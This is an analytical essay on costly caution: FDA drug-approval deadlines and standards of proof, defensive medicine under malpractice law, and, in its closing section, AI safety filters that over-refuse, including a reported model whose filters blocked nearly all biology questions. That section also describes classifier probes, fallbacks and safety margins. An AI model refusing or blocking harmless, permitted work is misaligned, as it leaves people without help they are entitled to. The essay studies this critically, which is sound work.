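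Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used more years of data and found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then again had more safety problems. Their evidence from advisory committees suggests that the FDA cut short the last stage of its work, when it settles a drug's warnings and plans how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*. After addressing what they reported as several clear errors and omitted variables, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the FDA's reply to the first study, so they were defending their own agency, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier result.

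Even if drugs approved near the FDA's review deadlines do have more safety problems, the deadlines may not be the cause. Reviewers can finish a straightforward application early, so those still open near the deadline may be the difficult ones. Drugs that raise difficult questions would probably have more safety problems however long the FDA took.

The piling-up is easier to interpret. Carpenter and colleagues observe that a missed deadline is visible at once and may lose the agency money, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and appears slowly. Before 1992, officials had more to fear from approving a drug than from waiting. The fees gave them a reason to fear waiting too, and the officials changed when they made decisions. This supports the idea that some of the earlier delay was self-protective, although officials who gave no thought to their careers would also try to meet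 a deadline their agency had agreed to.

### Approval on substitute measures

User fees shorten the FDA's review, but for many drugs the trials take longer than the review. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which shortens the trials. A company testing a cancer drug might have to wait years to learn whether patients live longer, but can see within months whether their tumours shrink. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure like tumour size, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

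Whether this works depends on how often the substitute measure correctly predicts benefit to patients and how quickly failed uses are withdrawn. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 to ordinary approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still undecided. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better. At least 9 had therefore gained ordinary approval without such proof, usually on the basis of another substitute measure.

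The programme can be worthwhile even with a success rate of 43%. Patients with few alternatives got 20 useful treatments years early, and many of them would accept the risk that a drug might not work. The case for the programme is weaker when a drug stays on sale long after the evidence has turned against it.

The clearest example is Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in 2011 because it appeared to reduce births before 37 weeks, which the agency used as a stand-in for better health in the baby. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found that it reduced neither premature births nor serious illness in newborns. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, twelve years after its approval.

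In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for early Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had run two trials. One suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline, and the other did not. Many experts did not trust amyloid clearance as a substitute for evidence that the drug helped patients. Ramachandran told Congress in *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* that the agency had relied on an unvalidated measure and overridden its independent advisers, who were worried about significant safety risks. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

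These cases weaken the argument that officials can always correct a hasty approval later. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval, and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs. Both changes reduce the harm from wrong approvals without delaying the approval of good drugs.

### Choosing the standard of proof

A trial can mislead by chance, so the FDA also has to decide how strong a result to require. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied the reasoning behind the threshold formula to clinical trials and asked what percentage would minimize the expected harm to patients. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the calculation in detail.

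Their method has four steps:

1. They score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 by adding its deaths in a year to the years of health lost to disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
2. They score the harm from taking a useless drug in the same way, using data on injuries from medical treatment. This comes to 0.07, and they use it for every disease.
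3. They assume that half of all drugs entering the trial work and half do not.
4. They choose the size of the trial and the pass mark together, so as to minimise expected harm.

In simplified form, the quantity they minimise is

½ × 0.07 × (chance of approving a useless drug) + ½ × severity × (chance of rejecting an effective drug) + harm during the trial.

The last term limits the size of the trial, because each extra participant may receive a useless drug and longer recruitment delays everyone else's access to an effective one.

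For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group and a pass mark that lets 27.9% of useless drugs through. The table uses the working paper's figures to compare this pass mark with one that lets 2.5% through in a trial of the same size, for 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones.

| | 27.9% pass mark | 2.5% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 27.9 | 2.5 |
| Effective drugs rejected | 1.2 | 19.1 |
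| Harm from useless drugs (× 0.07) | 1.95 | 0.18 |
| Harm from rejections (× 0.71) | 0.88 | 13.59 |
| Total harm | 2.83 | 13.77 |

For pancreatic cancer, the conventional standard does almost five times as much harm as the best pass mark, nearly all of it to patients who miss a drug that works. For prostate cancer, the best pass mark is 1.2%, which is stricter than the convention. Living with prostate cancer is on average slightly less harmful than the assumed side effects, so approving a useless drug does more harm than rejecting one that works. Because there are about 3.7 million patients, a trial of 2,414 people in each group is also worthwhile, and it makes both kinds of error rarer. In a trial of that size, the stricter mark reduces expected harm by only about a fifth. Isakov and colleagues' published ranges for the best pass mark are 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for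 prostate cancer.

The model is persuasive that one standard can't suit every disease, but its figure for pancreatic cancer depends on some generous assumptions. If only one drug in ten worked, the best pass mark for a trial of the same size would fall from 27.9% to about 9%. A looser standard could also lower the share of tested drugs that work, which the model treats as fixed. An ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing at 2.5% and better than 1 in 4 at 27.9%, so a company that privately doubts its drug has more reason to run the trial at the looser standard. Even so, with the other assumptions unchanged, the share would have to fall to about one in fifty for 2.5% to be the right pass mark.

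The value the model gives to an effective drug is more doubtful. When the FDA rejects an effective drug, the model counts the whole severity of the disease as the loss, as though the drug would have cured everyone. Many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best pass mark would be about 8%. If, in addition, only one drug in ten worked, it would be about 1.5%, which is stricter than the present convention. The model also assumes the same side effects for every drug and leaves out what patients and insurers pay. It therefore gives a good reason to look for excessive caution in approving drugs for deadly diseases, but it doesn't reliably measure how much there is.

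### Europe, single trials and vouchers

Downing, Zhang and Ross reported in 2017 that the FDA's median review of a new drug between 2011 and 2015 took 306 days, compared with 383 at the European Medicines Agency. This reversed the old drug lag, when Britain got new drugs years before the United States. The drawback is that Americans are now more often the first to discover a side effect, whereas during the lag American regulators could learn from what happened to British patients.

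In February 2026 Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then a senior official there, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would relax its requirements further. It would normally expect one well-run pivotal trial, the kind on which it bases approval, plus confirmatory evidence. It had usually asked for two pivotal trials since the 1960s. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that in 1997 Congress had already allowed approval based on one trial.

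Two trials are a much stricter test than one. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing each trial has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both, while an effective drug with a 90% chance of passing each has an 81% chance of passing both. Dropping the second trial therefore raises an effective drug's chance of approval by 9 percentage points, but makes a useless drug about 40 times as likely to be approved, unless the confirmatory evidence shows that it doesn't work. It also saves the cost of the trial and perhaps years of waiting.

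Makary and Prasad argue that better methods let the FDA and companies focus on one high-quality study. They predicted a surge in drug development, but Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, objects that they cited no evidence. In *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), BioCentury also doubts that the surge will come. One reason for doubt is that many recent drugs had only one pivotal trial anyway, as BioPharma Dive reports. Former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Their journal article doesn't bind the agency as a regulation would. In *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), Arnold & Porter describes Makary and Prasad's article as an opinion piece that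 signals the FDA's position.

The policy will probably matter most for common diseases. Cancer researchers have long relied on single trials, and BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that the new default extends the practice to fields that have not typically used it. A harmful drug for a common disease can reach millions of people, as Vioxx did. Yet Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures don't support requiring two trials either. Their best pass mark for diabetes is 1.3%, about half the conventional 2.5% but some twenty times looser than requiring two trials to pass at 2.5% each. On their assumptions, the FDA should ask for one large trial with a pass mark somewhat stricter than 2.5%. A second trial would still protect against errors that their model ignores, such as a badly chosen group of patients or a flaw in how the company ran the first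 trial.

The FDA is trying to shorten its reviews again. In June 2025 it announced a national priority voucher and promised companies that receive one a decision within one or two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve. Officials award the vouchers for work on national priorities, including unmet medical needs, affordable prices and manufacturing in the United States. Critics object that a low price or an American factory doesn't make a drug quicker to assess. The FDA says it can take longer if an application is incomplete or the trial results are ambiguous. That safeguard will work only if reviewers feel free to take longer over a drug that the agency's leaders have chosen for faster review.

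## Defensive medicine: what fear of lawsuits changes in care

A doctor who misses a diagnosis risks a lawsuit, much as an FDA official who approved a harmful drug risked a congressional hearing. Patients have sued about 31% of American doctors at some point in their careers, according to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of research on malpractice law. Defensive medicine means ordering tests, giving treatments or refusing patients mainly to reduce this risk. It is easier to study than officials' caution because some American patients can sue more easily than others, and one large group could not sue at all.

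### Extra care and refused care

Researchers divide defensive medicine into two forms. Assurance behaviour means ordering extra care that the doctor doesn't think the patient needs, such as a scan, a specialist's opinion or a night in hospital. Avoidance behaviour means withholding care, as when a surgeon stops performing operations that often go wrong or an obstetrician turns away women with complicated pregnancies.

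The two forms of defensive medicine affect spending in opposite directions. If a state makes it harder to sue, its doctors may order fewer unnecessary scans but also accept more patients with difficult cases, who need more scans. Total spending could stay the same while both forms declined.

Few defensive tests are completely useless. *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*, a 1994 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concludes that fear of lawsuits mostly makes doctors less willing to tolerate uncertainty, so they order expensive tests with a very small expected benefit. It adds that where expert panels would accept a more conservative approach, most doctors who test aggressively do so because they believe the tests are medically justified. A habit that began as self-protection can become what a doctor sincerely considers good practice, so it is hard to establish the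 motive by asking doctors.

### How negligence law and insurance encourage it

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor had a duty to treat them, fell below professional standards, and so caused an injury for which a court can award damages. Courts have traditionally based those standards on custom, meaning what competent doctors in the same field ordinarily do.

Suppose 30% of emergency doctors scan patients who seem well after a minor knock on the head. A doctor who skips the scan and misses a rare bleed can find colleagues to testify that most doctors would have skipped it too. If fear of lawsuits raises the share who scan to 70%, that defence becomes much weaker, and the doctors who still skip the scan have a reason to start scanning. Each doctor's extra test raises the standard for the rest, so testing can ratchet up without any regulator.

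There is good evidence that doctors respond to custom. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, studied states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. These states' rates of various treatments and tests moved 30–50% closer to the national average, with no sign of a change in patients' health. But moving closer to the average can mean less care as well as more, so custom increases care only if doctors have some other reason to prefer doing an extra test to omitting one.

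Doctors practice defensive medicine partly because a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary scan rarely does. Insurance is another reason, although *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999) describes it as having opposing effects. Malpractice insurers pay the damages and do not raise premiums much for doctors with a bad record, which could lead doctors to take too little care. But a lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation, and health insurers pay for most of the tests that might prevent one.

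Suppose a $1,000 scan reduces the chance of a lawsuit by 1 in 10,000, and the doctor would pay $50,000 to avoid being sued. The scan is worth $5 to her. If it is worth another $200 to the patient, its total benefit is $205, far below its cost. She wouldn't pay for the scan herself, but she has a reason to order it because the insurer pays.

Doctors also have trouble knowing what will keep them out of court. Kessler cites research on New York hospitals that found that medical care injured patients in nearly 4% of admissions in 1984, and that negligence caused about a quarter of those injuries. Only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation. Five sixths of the cases that ended in compensation showed no evidence of negligence. If careful doctors get sued anyway, being careful protects them less than having a long list of tests to show a jury.

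### What doctors report

The best-known survey took place in Pennsylvania in May 2003, when malpractice insurance there was expensive and hard to get. Studdert and colleagues received answers from 824 doctors in six specialties at high risk of lawsuits. Chan's *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* lists these as emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedics, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. Studdert and colleagues' 2005 paper reported that 93% of the respondents practised defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had ordered a clinically unnecessary scan. Of all respondents, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complex problems.

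Surveys like this exaggerate the problem in several ways. Doctors who worry most about lawsuits are probably the most likely to reply, and many of them want the law changed. This survey also covered the specialties most at risk, in a state with an insurance crisis. Above all, a doctor who orders one defensive scan a year counts the same as one who orders ten a day.

*Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review article, cites an estimate, based on asking about individual orders, that 2.9% of the cost of inpatient care is purely defensive and another 10.1% partly so. Nearly all the doctors in a risky specialty may therefore practise some defensive medicine while purely defensive care accounts for only a few percent of inpatient costs.

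Doctors elsewhere also report practising defensive medicine. *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* surveyed 204 doctors, and 78% reported some defensive practice, although only 14% had ever been involved in litigation. The National Health Service pays the damages when its hospital doctors are negligent, so most of those surveyed were not protecting their savings. Only 14% believed they worked in a blame-free culture, which suggests that they feared criticism as well as lawsuits. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites an estimate that about three quarters of doctors worldwide practise defensive medicine.

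### Heart patients and limits on damages

Economists have tried to measure defensive medicine by looking at what doctors do when the law changes. Many American states have made malpractice suits less threatening, most often by capping damages for pain and suffering. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined nearly all elderly patients treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. It compared trends in states that changed their laws with those in states that did not.

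Direct limits on liability, such as caps, reduced hospital spending on heart disease patients in the year after they fell ill by 5 to 9%. Indirect reforms had no substantial effect on spending. Neither kind made much difference to deaths, later heart attacks or heart failure. The savings were larger for patients with the milder form of heart disease, where doctors have more choice about how intensively to treat. That pattern fits defensive medicine better than a general fall in hospital spending would.

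Kessler and McClellan estimated that the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who was alive a year later. It could still have been worth the money, because such a patient may live several more years. If the average were five, the treatment would cost a little over $100,000 per year of life, near the lower of the two values Philipson and colleagues used to judge the FDA.

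Later researchers had trouble reproducing the savings. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) describes a 2006 attempt by the Congressional Budget Office, which also found that hospital spending fell by about 5% after reforms. But the fall shrank to 1.6%, too small to distinguish from chance, once the office accounted for differences in hospital prices before 1984, when Medicare changed how it paid hospitals. Sloan and Shadle (2009) found mixed results among patients with heart attacks, breast cancer, diabetes and strokes.

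Moghtaderi and colleagues then examined the caps that nine states adopted between 2002 and 2005. They used a 5% sample of Medicare patients, about two million people a year, and compared these states with 20 that had no caps. The rate of cardiac stress tests, which record how the heart responds to exertion, rose by about 4–6% relative to the other states. CT and MRI scans also increased in most versions of the analysis, and spending on laboratory tests and imaging rose by 4–5%. Testing should have fallen if doctors had been ordering tests mainly for fear of large awards. Operations to open or bypass blocked arteries did not increase and probably became rarer. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on deaths.

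A companion paper by the same researchers helps explain the rise in stress tests. It found that doctors were investigating suspected heart disease about as often as before, but were starting with stress tests more often and catheterisation less often. In catheterisation, a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries, which gives a clearer answer but carries more risk. After an initial stress test, fewer patients went on to have a catheter or an operation. Doctors seem to have become less cautious and more willing to accept an uncertain result, even though they ordered more stress tests. A simple count of tests can therefore be a poor measure of defensive medicine.

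This does little to explain why CT scans became more common. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a Cato Institute brief, also reports higher spending on doctors' services after the caps. Doctors may have accepted riskier patients, but the brief acknowledges that spending data cannot show what doctors did differently or why.

Courtemanche and Garuccio view caps more favourably. After reviewing more than 100 results, they conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce overall spending and the amount of care without making patients worse off, except in diagnostic testing and obstetrics, where the results conflict. The exception for tests matters because unnecessary testing is the form of defensive medicine people complain about most. Their method also gives a small study of one state as much weight as a large national one, and they treat a result of no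 effect as partly uninformative. A hospital association paid for the review, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

### The estimate of $55.6 billion

*National Costs Of The Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimated that defensive medicine cost the United States $45.6 billion in 2008, or about 2% of health spending. It estimated the cost of the whole malpractice system at $55.6 billion, or 2.4%. That total also included $5.7 billion in payments to claimants and about $4 billion for other items, such as legal costs and doctors' lost working time. People often mistakenly quote the $55.6 billion total as the cost of defensive medicine alone, as the 2019 review *Defensive Medicine* does.

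*Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* attributes $38.8 billion of the defensive spending to hospitals and $6.8 billion to doctors' services. Mello and colleagues warned that these were the least certain parts of their total, and McKnight's quotes them as saying the figures rest on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations". The American Medical Association, which campaigns for caps on damages, has put the cost of liability pressure much higher, at $84–151 billion a year, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Medical liability costs estimated*.

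The $45.6 billion figure measures spending, some of which helped patients. Mello said in *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2010) that malpractice law also compensates injured people and may deter careless treatment. She and her colleagues thought changing the law would probably save less money than changing how insurers pay doctors, so that doctors no longer earn more by providing more services.

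### Military hospitals, where some patients could not sue

Caps only limit what a patient can win. To find out what doctors would do with no threat of a lawsuit, Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military's health system, which insures service members, their families and military retirees. For the period they examined, 2003 to 2013, the law divided its patients like this:

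| Patient | Treated in a military hospital | Treated in a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital would not be enough, because military hospitals might treat everyone less intensively. The researchers therefore subtracted the difference between the hospitals for patients who could sue in both:

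effect of immunity = (active duty, military − active duty, civilian) − (others, military − others, civilian).

Suppose an index of treatment intensity is 90 for active-duty patients in military hospitals and 100 for those in civilian hospitals. For other patients, it is 96 in military hospitals and 101 in civilian ones. The gap between hospitals is 10 points for active-duty patients and 5 points for other patients, so immunity from lawsuits accounts for the extra 5 points among active-duty patients.

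Frakes and Gruber used about 2.4 million hospital admissions to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced the intensity of care by about 5%. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), so most of the defensive care came during diagnosis. A gap remained when the researchers compared patients who had the same doctor, so it is unlikely that military hospitals simply assigned active-duty patients to less aggressive doctors.

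Patients' choice of hospital might still have depended on how sick they were, so Frakes and Gruber used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed some active-duty patients into civilian hospitals where they could sue. Care for active-duty patients near a closed hospital then became about 3–4% more intensive relative to care for other patients in the same areas.

The increase is in the expected direction but looks too large. In the online appendix, Frakes and Gruber report that a closure moved only about 13% of active-duty admissions out of military hospitals. If losing immunity makes care 5% more intensive, moving 13% of patients should raise the average by about 0.7%. The patients who moved may have had conditions that leave doctors unusual freedom, or the closures may have changed active-duty care in some other way. Estimates also vary with the method, from about 2% to 4% for conditions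 whose treatment patients could not postpone to above 10% in some versions that include patients of all ages. The 5% figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The researchers found no sign that immunity harmed patients, measured by deaths within 90 days and within a year, unplanned readmissions within 30 days, and incidents that threatened patients' safety. But only about 1 patient in 200 died within 90 days. If immunity had raised that rate by a tenth, causing one more death per 2,000 patients, the harm would have been serious but hard to detect. NBER's summary calls the results on outcomes "not dispositive".

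A later study of births in the same health system shows why the comparison with other patients matters. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found that care away from military bases was slightly more intensive and led to notably better outcomes. Immunity is an unlikely explanation, because most of the mothers were probably family members, who could sue wherever they gave birth. Military and civilian hospitals also seem to differ in quality, and a study that compared only active-duty patients would have confused that difference with the effect of the law.

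It is hard to say how far the 5% applies to civilian medicine. Active-duty patients are younger and healthier than most, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary. A civilian doctor who earns a fee for each test has a reason to order it even when nobody can sue, so immunity might change less. But civilian doctors are also more exposed to lawsuits, because family members who sue over treatment in a military hospital sue the government. According to *A Fear of Lawsuits Really Does Seem to Result in Extra Medical*, Gruber regards the estimate as a kind of ceiling for realistic reforms, because no state is likely to abolish malpractice suits altogether. Since 2020, Congress has allowed service members to claim compensation from the Defense Department for malpractice, though they still cannot go to court.

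This is the strongest evidence of motive in any of the older cases, because doctors in the same hospitals gave more care to patients who could sue. Patient outcomes suggest, but don't prove, that the extra care was excessive.

### Whether the fear protects anyone

Doctors who spend more seem to get sued less. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Jena and colleagues compared doctors in Florida hospitals. Among internists, the highest spenders averaged $39,379 per admission and faced a 0.3% chance of a claim in the following year. The lowest spenders averaged $19,725 and faced a 1.5% chance.

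At 100 admissions a year, a high-spending doctor would cost patients and insurers about $2 million a year more than a low-spending one. The extra spending would lower the doctor's chance of a claim by 1.2 percentage points, so avoiding one claim would cost about $164 million. Nobody would pay that for the legal protection alone, but much of the spending may have had nothing to do with lawsuits, since some doctors see sicker patients than hospital records show. As Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* explains, higher spending could reduce claims by preventing errors, which would benefit patients, or by persuading lawyers and courts that the doctor had been thorough, which would not.

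If errors were the main reason, greater legal pressure should make care safer. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review in *JAMA* by Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and Studdert, examined 37 studies of whether it does. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of 7 studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. In obstetrics, 9 studies found no link and 7 found limited evidence of one. Most of these studies compared more liability with less, so they show that adding to the present level of fear does little for patients, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if that fear disappeared.

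The best evidence that fear of lawsuits can also restrain doctors comes from births. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) studied American births between 1989 and 2001 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering led to more caesarean sections and more complications of labour. A caesarean usually pays better than a vaginal delivery but can injure the mother, so a doctor who has less to fear from a lawsuit may perform more of them.

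Currie and MacLeod also studied reforms of joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect the whole award from any one defendant, usually the hospital. Limiting that rule leaves doctors liable for more of the harm they cause, and it reduced caesareans and complications. Other studies of caesarean rates have had mixed results. But if Currie and MacLeod are right, unnecessary operations were often a profitable risk for obstetricians, the law discouraged them, and weakening it made patients worse off.

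### Harm from unnecessary tests and refusals

An unnecessary test can injure a patient directly. Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, estimated that the roughly 93 million CT scans Americans had in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or about one for every 900 scans. If 5% of those scans were defensive, they would account for some 5,000 of the cancers. The projection shares the linear no-threshold model's uncertainty at low doses.

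A CT scan of the abdomen delivers about 1 rem. The NRC would have a nuclear plant spend up to $5,200 to spare a worker that dose, which is more than most scans cost. The legal dose limits do not cover radiation that doctors give their patients, because the patient is supposed to benefit. A patient with a serious chance of a dangerous illness clearly benefits, but one scanned mainly to protect the doctor takes the radiation risk and gets very little in return.

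False alarms also do harm. Suppose doctors test 1,000 patients for a disease that 5 of them have, and the test is right 95% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. It will detect nearly all 5 but also flag about 50 healthy people. Some of those healthy people will then have a biopsy or a catheter, and a few may suffer bleeding or infection from a procedure they did not need. As doctors test patients who are less likely to be ill, the number of false alarms per 1,000 patients hardly changes, while the number of people the test helps falls towards zero.

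Avoidance behaviour may do more damage than extra tests, but it is harder to measure. When a surgeon declines a risky patient, the patient loses little if a colleague operates the next day, but may die if nobody nearby will operate. Either way, the refusal doesn't appear in the surgeon's billing records, where researchers usually look. Courtemanche and Garuccio find that caps on damages generally increase the supply of doctors, so legal pressure probably makes care harder to find in some places.

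### Caps, guidelines and compensation without fault

Caps reduce the size of awards and probably the number of claims, but much of what doctors dislike about lawsuits remains. More than 70% of malpractice claims end without a payment, and a cap doesn't help a doctor who spends four years defending herself and wins. This may be why doctors in states with caps still worry about being sued, as the Commonwealth Fund reports. The patients who receive less money under a cap are those with the worst injuries.

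Making malpractice claims quicker and less burdensome to defend might work about as well. From their data on elderly heart patients, Kessler and McClellan predicted that resolving every claim six months sooner would cut the cost of hospital treatment by 2.8%, and that reducing the burden of legal defence by a quarter would cut the intensity of treatment by about 6%. They did not expect patients to do worse in either case. These predictions come from a model of reforms that no state had tried, so they deserve less confidence than measured effects.

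A second remedy protects doctors who follow an approved guideline. For a minor head injury, the guideline might list the signs that call for a scan. A doctor who skipped the scan because the patient had none of those signs would be protected in court, even if many colleagues would have ordered one. Extra tests would then no longer raise the standard doctors are judged by. Unlike a cap, this remedy would also keep some pressure on doctors who fall below the guideline.

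Few malpractice cases depend on whether the doctor followed a guideline. Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest Impact Of Safe Harbor Rule May Be To Improve Patient Safety*, reviewed 266 claims in Oregon and judged that a safe harbor rule would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in about 1% of them. Doctors might still order fewer tests if they believed the rule protected them. However, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made lawsuits over emergency care harder to win by generally requiring patients to prove gross negligence, and Waxman and colleagues found in 2014 that emergency doctors there kept ordering CT and MRI scans at the same rate. Either the doctors did not trust the law to protect them, or fear of lawsuits influenced their testing less than they thought.

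In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a new account of malpractice that gives custom less weight. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this account courts should judge whether care was reasonable, and may take guidelines into account. If courts adopt it, a doctor could defend skipping a test even after most colleagues had started ordering it.

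New Zealand went further in 1974 and largely replaced lawsuits over injuries with a public fund. Patients injured by treatment can claim without proving negligence, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. The fund can pay more injured patients this way, and less of the money goes to lawyers. Yet doctors there can still face complaints and disciplinary hearings, which they may fear as much as lawsuits. *Defensive changes in medical practice and the complaints process* (Cunningham and Dovey, 2006) found that some doctors responded to complaints by practising defensively.

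Shifting the burden of proof to hospitals seems to have made defensive medicine worse in China. From April 2002, hospitals had to prove that they had not caused an injury through negligence. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, a 2026 analysis of Chinese court judgments, reports that some hospitals responded by practicing defensively and overtreating patients. It does not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the income that hospitals earned from tests and drugs.

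On this evidence, guidelines are the most promising remedy where good ones exist, because they address the standard of care and leave negligent doctors liable. Caps on damages have been studied the most, but the research does not show that they reliably reduce unnecessary tests.

### When an AI system reads the scan too

Doctors increasingly use AI to examine scans for signs of disease, which gives a patient's lawyer a new kind of evidence. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When the radiologist had worked without AI, about 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the system had flagged it and the radiologist had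 disagreed.

Suppose such a system reads 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a bleed, and flags 9 of those along with 50 healthy ones. The radiologist gains nothing legally by correctly overruling the 50 false alarms, since none of those patients will sue. But if he wrongly overrules one real bleed, most jurors in the experiment would hold the record of it against him. His safest course legally is to order another test for all 59 patients, even if he thinks most of them don't need one.

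The participants read a short description, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. The experiment also suggests a partial remedy. When the researchers told participants how often the system raised false alarms, fewer sided with the patient against a radiologist who had overruled it.

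## AI safety filters that block harmless requests

A developer worried about misuse of its AI system can make it refuse more requests, much as a doctor worried about a lawsuit can order another scan. The system will then also refuse some requests that are harmless or worth helping with, which researchers call over-refusal. One such refusal usually does little damage, since the user can rephrase the question or try another system. But everyone who uses a popular model goes through the same filter, so one badly set threshold can block a whole field of work. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a model whose filters blocked almost every question about biology.

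### Where a refusal comes from

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. A trained model reads a request before declining it, so it can give reasons, ask what the answer is for or help with the harmless part. Developers also add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A classifier can block a request before the model starts processing it.

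Anthropic's filter against hacking has two stages, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. A detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block.

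When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model in Anthropic's apps, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Programmers who connect their own software to the model get no fallback by default, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, so a blocked request may fail.

If a filter falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing, developers can justify blocking requests at a lower chance of harm, because a user with a harmless request loses only the difference between the two models' answers. Suppose a harmful answer causes a loss of 100,000 and refusing a harmless question causes a loss of 10. The developer should then refuse when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. If the fallback causes a loss of only 1, the developer should use it when the chance is above about 1 in 100,000, provided the weaker model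 can't do the same harm.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Classifiers make mistakes, so a filter that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would let some of those through. And people who find a small gap in the filter will usually reach only requests in the margin, whose answers are of little use to an attacker.

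Suppose a filter screens 10,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. Without a safety margin, it stops 8 of the harmful requests and also blocks 50 harmless ones; with a margin, it stops all 10 and blocks 500 harmless ones. The margin stops 2 more harmful requests but blocks 450 more harmless ones, or 225 for each additional harmful request stopped. The margin is excessive if a harmful answer does less than 225 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked request.

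### What published refusal rates leave out

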